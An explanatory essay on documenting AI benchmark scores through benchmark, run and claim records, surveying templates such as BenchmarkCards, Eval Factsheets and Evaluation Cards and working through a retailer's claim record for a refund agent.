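Many of the facts needed to interpret a score correctly are already public but scattered across the benchmark's paper, its code and the developer's announcement. Researchers have designed standard records to collect them. A team needs three records to check a claim.

| Record | What it describes | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark record | What the tasks measure, where they came from and what is wrong with them | When someone finds a fault or releases a new version |
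| Run record | How someone obtained one score, including the model, settings, tools and grading | With every run |
| Claim record | What someone concludes from the score, and the evidence for it | When the evidence, the model or the job changes |

For example, GPQA's benchmark record would describe its multiple-choice science questions and give its makers' purpose, which was to study how people can supervise AI systems that may know more than they do (scalable oversight). A run record would show that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87%.

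In *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Reuel notes that Anthropic presented this score as evidence of graduate-level reasoning. She adds that one reader might take it to mean the model can write a research paper, and another that it can help with high-school homework. Neither task appears in the benchmark record, which covers only the reasoning needed to answer multiple-choice questions in three sciences. The benchmark and run records can both be accurate, so a reader will see the mismatch only by comparing them with the claim.

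### From datasheets to evaluation cards

Researchers first developed such records for data and models. Timnit Gebru and colleagues designed datasheets for datasets, questionnaires about where data came from, what it contains and how people should use it. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which describe a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups of people. Bordes, Ross and colleagues point out in *Eval Factsheets* (2025) that model cards include test scores but have no structured place to record how the developer obtained them or what assumptions lie behind them.

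*BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to benchmarks. Its template covers a benchmark's purpose, data, methods, targeted risks, and ethical and legal matters. It has separate fields for limitations and for "out-of-scope uses", defined as applications or interpretations that misrepresent the benchmark.

Eval Factsheets, from researchers at Meta, has 27 questions and covers any kind of evaluation, including those with human judges. An evaluation's makers choose among four purposes: developing a model, selecting one, deciding whether to deploy it, and research. Bordes and colleagues explain that these purposes conflict, because an evaluation for development should be fast and help engineers find errors, whereas one for deployment should cover rare but serious failures. A retailer that finds only "development" on a factsheet has a reason to look for another evaluation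 before letting an agent pay refunds.

Two other templates from 2025 are for reporting evaluations. EvalCards is a general format, and STREAM is a standard for chemical and biological evaluations in the documents developers publish about their models. Readers of those documents need to know, for example, whether an evaluation included laboratory work, because language models have helped novices much more clearly with written biology problems than with practical ones.

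*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 earlier templates and tools, including these, and found that none joined a reporting framework with information about both benchmarks and runs. Its public website does this automatically by combining existing databases, and offers a detailed view for researchers and a plain-language one for policymakers.

### Rating the benchmarks

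*BetterBench* instead has outsiders grade each benchmark against a list. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) interviewed more than 20 people who build, use or study benchmarks and settled on 46 criteria covering design, implementation, documentation and maintenance. At least two reviewers scored each benchmark, giving 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for mentioning it without meeting it, and 0 otherwise. The researchers regard an average of 10 as reasonably good.

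| Stage | Average for 24 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Design | 10.8 |
| Implementation | 6.2 |
| Documentation | 10.1 |
| Maintenance | 9.6 |

Implementation scored lowest partly because 17 of the 24 benchmarks had no easy way to reproduce their published results. Fourteen had neither repeated runs nor any estimate of uncertainty, so readers could not tell real differences between models from noise. MMLU had the lowest overall rating, 5.5, while GPQA received 11.0. Developers had been reporting scores on both side by side without mentioning the difference in quality.

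A good rating doesn't show that a benchmark supports a particular claim. GPQA passes the threshold of 10, but its score alone can't show that a model reasons well. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues say that judging construct validity would require experts in each field, and that their ratings are not enough to decide whether a benchmark suits a specific use. They also weight every criterion equally, so comments in the code count as much as a definition of the ability being tested. The ratings are most useful for finding a poorly made benchmark before a team spends money on it.

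### Fields that can rule out a claim

Most fields in these templates help people find or run a benchmark. Six kinds of information can show that a claim goes too far.

| Information | BetterBench criterion | BenchmarkCards field | Eval Factsheets field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Use cases or types of user | Goal; audience | Purpose |
| Excluded uses | How people should and shouldn't use the score | Out-of-scope uses | Part of known limitations |
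| Construct definition | Definition of the ability and its link to the tasks | Goal; tasks | Principles tested |
| Task source | How the makers collected the data | Source; annotation | Input and output sources |
| Known flaws | Limitations | Limitations | Known limitations |
| Validity evidence | Partly covered, for example by the use of experts | Validation | Alignment validation |

The sample factsheet for HumanEval lists the benchmark as unsuitable for judging production code because it has no tests for style, documentation or security. Style and documentation were among the reasons METR's reviewers gave for rejecting patches that had passed their tests. A manager who read this entry would know not to use a HumanEval score to predict how much code a team could merge. The factsheet for MT-Bench rules out using the benchmark to assess safety because it doesn't test for harmful outputs,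 although researchers have used it to measure alignment.

An out-of-scope entry is useful only if it names a claim. Sokol and colleagues' sample card for the bias benchmark BBQ gives the out-of-scope use as "Deploying models without addressing biases". This is sensible advice about models, but it doesn't rule out any interpretation of a BBQ score. A better entry would warn against reporting accuracy alone as a measure of bias.

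Known flaws matter most in agent benchmarks, because grading agents is complicated. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of guidelines for designing and grading tasks. The guidelines draw on experience building benchmarks, a survey of good practice and previously reported faults. One such fault is that τ-bench counts empty responses as successes. This can happen when the agent should change nothing, such as when it should refuse a refund, because the shop's records already match the correct final state. If 20 of 100 tasks were like this and no other check applied, an agent that never replied could score 20%.

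Such faults can make an agent's measured performance wrong by up to 100% in relative terms, so an agent whose correct score is 20% might score 40%. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reduced the overestimate of performance by 33%. A retailer considering τ²-bench should check whether the benchmark has inherited the empty-response fault, especially if the retailer refuses many requests.

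### What a run record contains

Two people can get different scores for what looks like the same model, and a benchmark record can't explain why. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists details that could, starting with the system's name, its version and whether someone has fine-tuned it. The evaluator should also record how they reached the model (directly or through an assistant), its settings and tools, the limit on text or queries, and the hardware where relevant. They should say who or what graded the answers, because a language model may favour answers from models in its own family.

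Reuel, Chim and colleagues checked how often such details are available. Their database holds about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They grouped the results by model, benchmark and metric, then checked each group for the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum answer length. For agents, they also looked for the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. At least one of the details they looked for was missing from 96.5% of the groups, and every agent benchmark lacked both the evaluation plan and the run limits.

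For 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% on average. Part of the gap may come from how the database collects results, since it may miss settings given in a long PDF. Some recent models also don't let users choose a temperature.

The missing details make it hard to explain conflicting scores. Reported scores for GPT-5 on the mathematics test MATH-500 range from 84.7% to 98.9%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models. More than one organisation had reported the same metric for the same model in only 181 cases. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than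 the researchers' 5% threshold, which does not account for chance variation.

To reduce such confusion, Evaluation Cards traces each score through up to five levels: the family of benchmarks, any collection that includes the benchmark, the benchmark itself, the part of it that someone ran, and the metric. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% "on MATH" refers to its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis.

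The researchers also found that the median benchmark had only three of 28 documentation fields filled in, or 10.7%. This probably reflects gaps in the database more than poor documentation by the benchmark makers, since only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have a matching card in it. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, documentation was 93% complete for those with a card and 11% for the rest.

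### A claim record for the refund system

Suppose the refund retailer wants to use the public 1,000-task benchmark on which model A scored 82.5% and model B scored 81%. The benchmark's record might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Construct | Reaching the outcome that the benchmark's own refund policy requires |
| Task source | Requests invented by the makers: 700 simple returns, 200 partial refunds and 100 disputes |
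| Intended use | Comparing agents on routine written requests |
| Excluded uses | Estimating success at a particular shop; judging resistance to fraud; approving unsupervised payments |
| Known flaws | An agent that does nothing passes when it should refuse; no check that the agent asked for confirmation |
| Validity evidence | Retail staff reviewed the tasks, but nobody has compared scores with results in use |

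According to the run record, a named version of model B attempted each task once, with the benchmark's tools and a fixed spending limit. A program graded the results. The model passed 595 simple returns, 150 partial refunds and 65 disputes, for a total of 810 tasks.

People at the retailer now want to make four claims. For each, the claim record lists the evidence they have, the evidence they lack and the wording they may use.

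| Claim | Evidence held | Evidence missing | Permitted wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model B scores 81% on this benchmark | 810 passes in 1,000 tasks; a full run record | Repeated runs | "Model B passed 81% of the tasks in one run with these settings." |
| Model B handles our refunds better than model A | Results by type, reweighted to the retailer's mix: 75% for B, 64.5% for A | A comparison on the retailer's own requests | "Model B should do better on our mix of requests if its results for each type carry over." |
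| Model B will resolve 81% of our requests | The reweighted results, which point to a lower figure | A test on the retailer's own requests | "We estimate 71% to 79% if the results carry over. We have not tested this." |
| Model B can issue refunds without review | 190 failures, not sorted into wrong payments and other errors | About 3,000 representative requests without a wrong payment; tests of fraud and consistency | "We have not shown that this is safe. Staff must approve every refund." |

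The run record is almost enough to support the first claim. The second is reasonable because model B's lead of 10.5 points on the retailer's mix has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But this estimate of the lead assumes that disputes at the retailer are as hard as those in the benchmark.

The third claim applies a real number to the wrong mix of requests. The corrected estimate is less precise, with a margin of error of 3.8 points compared with 2.4 for the original score, because disputes make up 30% of the retailer's requests but the benchmark has only 100 disputes.

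The fourth claim is about rare mistakes, but the overall score counts paying the wrong person the same as giving a poor explanation. Even two wrong payments among the 190 failures would put the observed rate above the finance director's limit of one request in 1,000. The benchmark record also explicitly excludes this use.

The team can strengthen the wording as it gathers evidence. If model B also wins on a private test of past requests, the team can drop the condition from the second claim. For the fourth claim, the team might first seek approval for something narrower, such as paying simple returns without review, and collect its 3,000 requests from simple returns alone. Each entry should have a date and a named owner, and should lapse if the supplier updates the model or the retailer changes its policy.

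### Qualified claims

The last column of the claim record is a way to follow Practice 3.3 of NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks, which covers reporting qualified claims. Researchers at Princeton University support the practice and want evaluators to add three qualifications about reliability.

They say that evaluators shouldn't present a single run as proof that a model can do something reliably, so the first permitted wording includes "in one run". Evaluators also shouldn't assume that a more accurate model is more reliable. If a new version of model B scored 85%, the retailer could report the higher score, but it would need repeated runs before saying that the agent had become more consistent. A claim should also state whether a person will check the system's work. "Model B is ready for refunds" could mean that it may draft decisions for staff or that it may pay customers by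 itself.

Whether a claim can be qualified depends on what the evaluator publishes. In Practice 3.2, NIST recommends that evaluators consider reporting results for individual tasks as well as totals. The retailer used results for individual tasks to adjust the scores to its own mix of tasks.

### No leaderboard without an audit trail

The retailer writes its claim record for its own use, but many people who see a published leaderboard score will never look for such a record. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a supplier's presentation, concludes that the model can take over routine bug reports, and reorganises a team around it. The director never learns that the model may have seen some of the tasks in training or that OpenAI has abandoned the benchmark.

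Ganhotra proposes a norm of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail should accompany the score wherever someone publishes it and contain:

- how people reviewed the tasks, and which ones they removed;
- details that the tests require but the task descriptions leave out, such as the name of a function;
- what the organisers did to limit leaks of the answers;
- how much uncertainty remains;
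- a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark.

The second score is the most useful item for a buyer because it can change the ranking. Suppose auditors find that 100 of 500 coding tasks are faulty or have leaked.

| | All 500 tasks | The 400 clean tasks | The 100 suspect tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 400 passes (80%) | 310 passes (77.5%) | 90 passes |
| Model Y | 390 passes (78%) | 330 passes (82.5%) | 60 passes |

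Model X leads on the full benchmark, but model Y leads by five points on the clean tasks. A buyer told only that "some tasks may have leaked" would know there may be a problem, but not that it changes which model leads.

Ganhotra cites work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) that suggests such differences can be large. On two coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, they found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the problems most and least similar to their training data. Problems that resemble a lot of existing code may also be easier, which could explain some of the gap.

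To calculate a second score, someone has to know which tasks are faulty. OpenAI published the overall findings of its two coding audits, but Ganhotra points out that it didn't publish its label for each task. A buyer therefore can't remove the tasks OpenAI considered broken and recalculate a supplier's score. Publishing the labels would also let benchmark makers and rival developers challenge individual judgements.

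A company with a private benchmark could describe its review process and its checks for leaks without releasing the tasks, but readers would have to trust the description. The records behind a private score are therefore weaker evidence unless an outsider has inspected the tasks.

### Do records change what teams choose?

Sokol and colleagues showed an example benchmark card to ten people with experience of evaluating models, and most said such cards would help them choose and understand benchmarks. Eight of the ten were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, so the study provides little evidence about company buyers. The interviewers asked for opinions and did not compare the choices people made with and without a card.

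Several participants suggested adding an example of a task and its answer, which the template lacked. One said it was the first thing they would look for. A single example can reveal a mismatch faster than a list of fields. For instance, a retailer that reads one GPQA question will see at once that it has nothing to do with refunds.

The evidence on *Evaluation Cards* is similar. Reuel, Chim and colleagues interviewed people who run evaluations or use them in policy work (the paper gives the number as both 10 and 12). Feedback was mostly positive, and one participant called the time saved "huge". The researchers recruited participants through their own networks and had not yet run the systematic test they planned of how well people can use the system. In her talk, Reuel says many benchmark creators have adopted the BetterBench checklist, but she gives no figures. Adoption may improve benchmarks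 even if buyers never read the ratings.

Other evidence suggests that a poor rating may not stop people from using a benchmark. The City of Amsterdam's team used MMLU in work published in 2026, although *BetterBench* had rated it lowest two years earlier. The team may not have known about the rating, and MMLU had the advantage of being available in Dutch.

Specific findings about faults seem to have more influence. Such findings led OpenAI to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and Artificial Analysis to drop SWE-Bench Pro. But these organisations had investigated the faults or measured their effects themselves, so their decisions don't show that a busy buyer would respond to an entry on a card.

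An experiment could test whether these records help teams choose suitable benchmarks. Researchers could give every team a written objective and a list of benchmarks, provide the records to half of the teams, and count how many teams in each group choose a benchmark that experts had already judged suitable. If 50% of teams choose a suitable one without the records, about 90 teams in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 70%.

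### Objections to relying on records

Filling in these templates is voluntary and takes time. According to Reuel, Chim and colleagues, earlier documentation that people had to complete by hand did not spread widely. They instead extract the information automatically from what people have already published.

Automatically extracted cards can contain mistakes. Sokol and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to draft 100 cards from benchmark papers and asked the papers' authors to check them. Of the 25 who replied, ten said everything was correct or needed only minor clarification. Others corrected dataset sizes, grading methods or descriptions of the data's source. A retailer should use an extracted card as a guide to the original paper and check any entry that affects its decision.

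Even sample records published to demonstrate a template can be unreliable. The MT-Bench factsheet by Bordes and colleagues gives the size as 80 questions but describes the design as a continuous arena with regular updates. That description fits Chatbot Arena, which the factsheet lists as a similar benchmark, so Bordes and colleagues may have confused the two. The difference matters to a reader who wants to know whether a model could have memorized the questions.

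Benchmark makers also can't list flaws they haven't noticed. Wang and colleagues, who audited benchmarks with an AI agent, argue that tasks written by experts often contain hidden assumptions that human reviewers can't reliably catch. The engineers who approved SWE-bench Verified in 2024 missed many of the faults that OpenAI later found in its hardest tasks. Records should therefore have room for outsiders' findings. Sokol and colleagues keep their cards in a public repository where anyone can propose changes. They suggest reviewing each edit and alerting the benchmark's owners to it, since someone might alter a card dishonestly.

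Records go out of date as models improve and answers leak. A card written for SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 would have described a carefully checked benchmark, but 18 months later it would have misled anyone choosing between the best models. *Evaluation Cards* has a voluntary field in which developers can state whether a benchmark is active, retired or replaced. It reports that the field was empty for all 635 benchmarks in its database, although the system was new. Until developers fill it in, a buyer can at least check a card's date and search for later audits.

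Developers have a reason to leave out details that make a score look weaker. *Evaluation Cards* shows readers which fields are empty, but it gives no grades and sets no pass mark. Buyers can treat a blank as missing evidence and narrow their claims to match. A large customer can also make a full run record a condition of purchase. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues suggest using government contracts and legislation to make reporting more consistent.

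A developer might complete every field and present the full record as proof of a good evaluation. Reuel, Chim and colleagues warn about this risk and acknowledge they can't fully prevent it. In their database, the record for MMLU-Pro has 26 of its 28 fields filled, yet 98% of the benchmark's reported results lack a setting needed to repeat them. The records also have no separate field for contamination, so one can be complete without any information on whether the benchmark's answers have leaked.

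The buyer writes the claim record, so suppliers' incentives affect it less, but people inside the company have incentives too. The team that built the refund agent may want to describe the evidence generously so that its project can go ahead. The finance director, who will have to answer for any wrong payments, should therefore approve the wording of the fourth claim.
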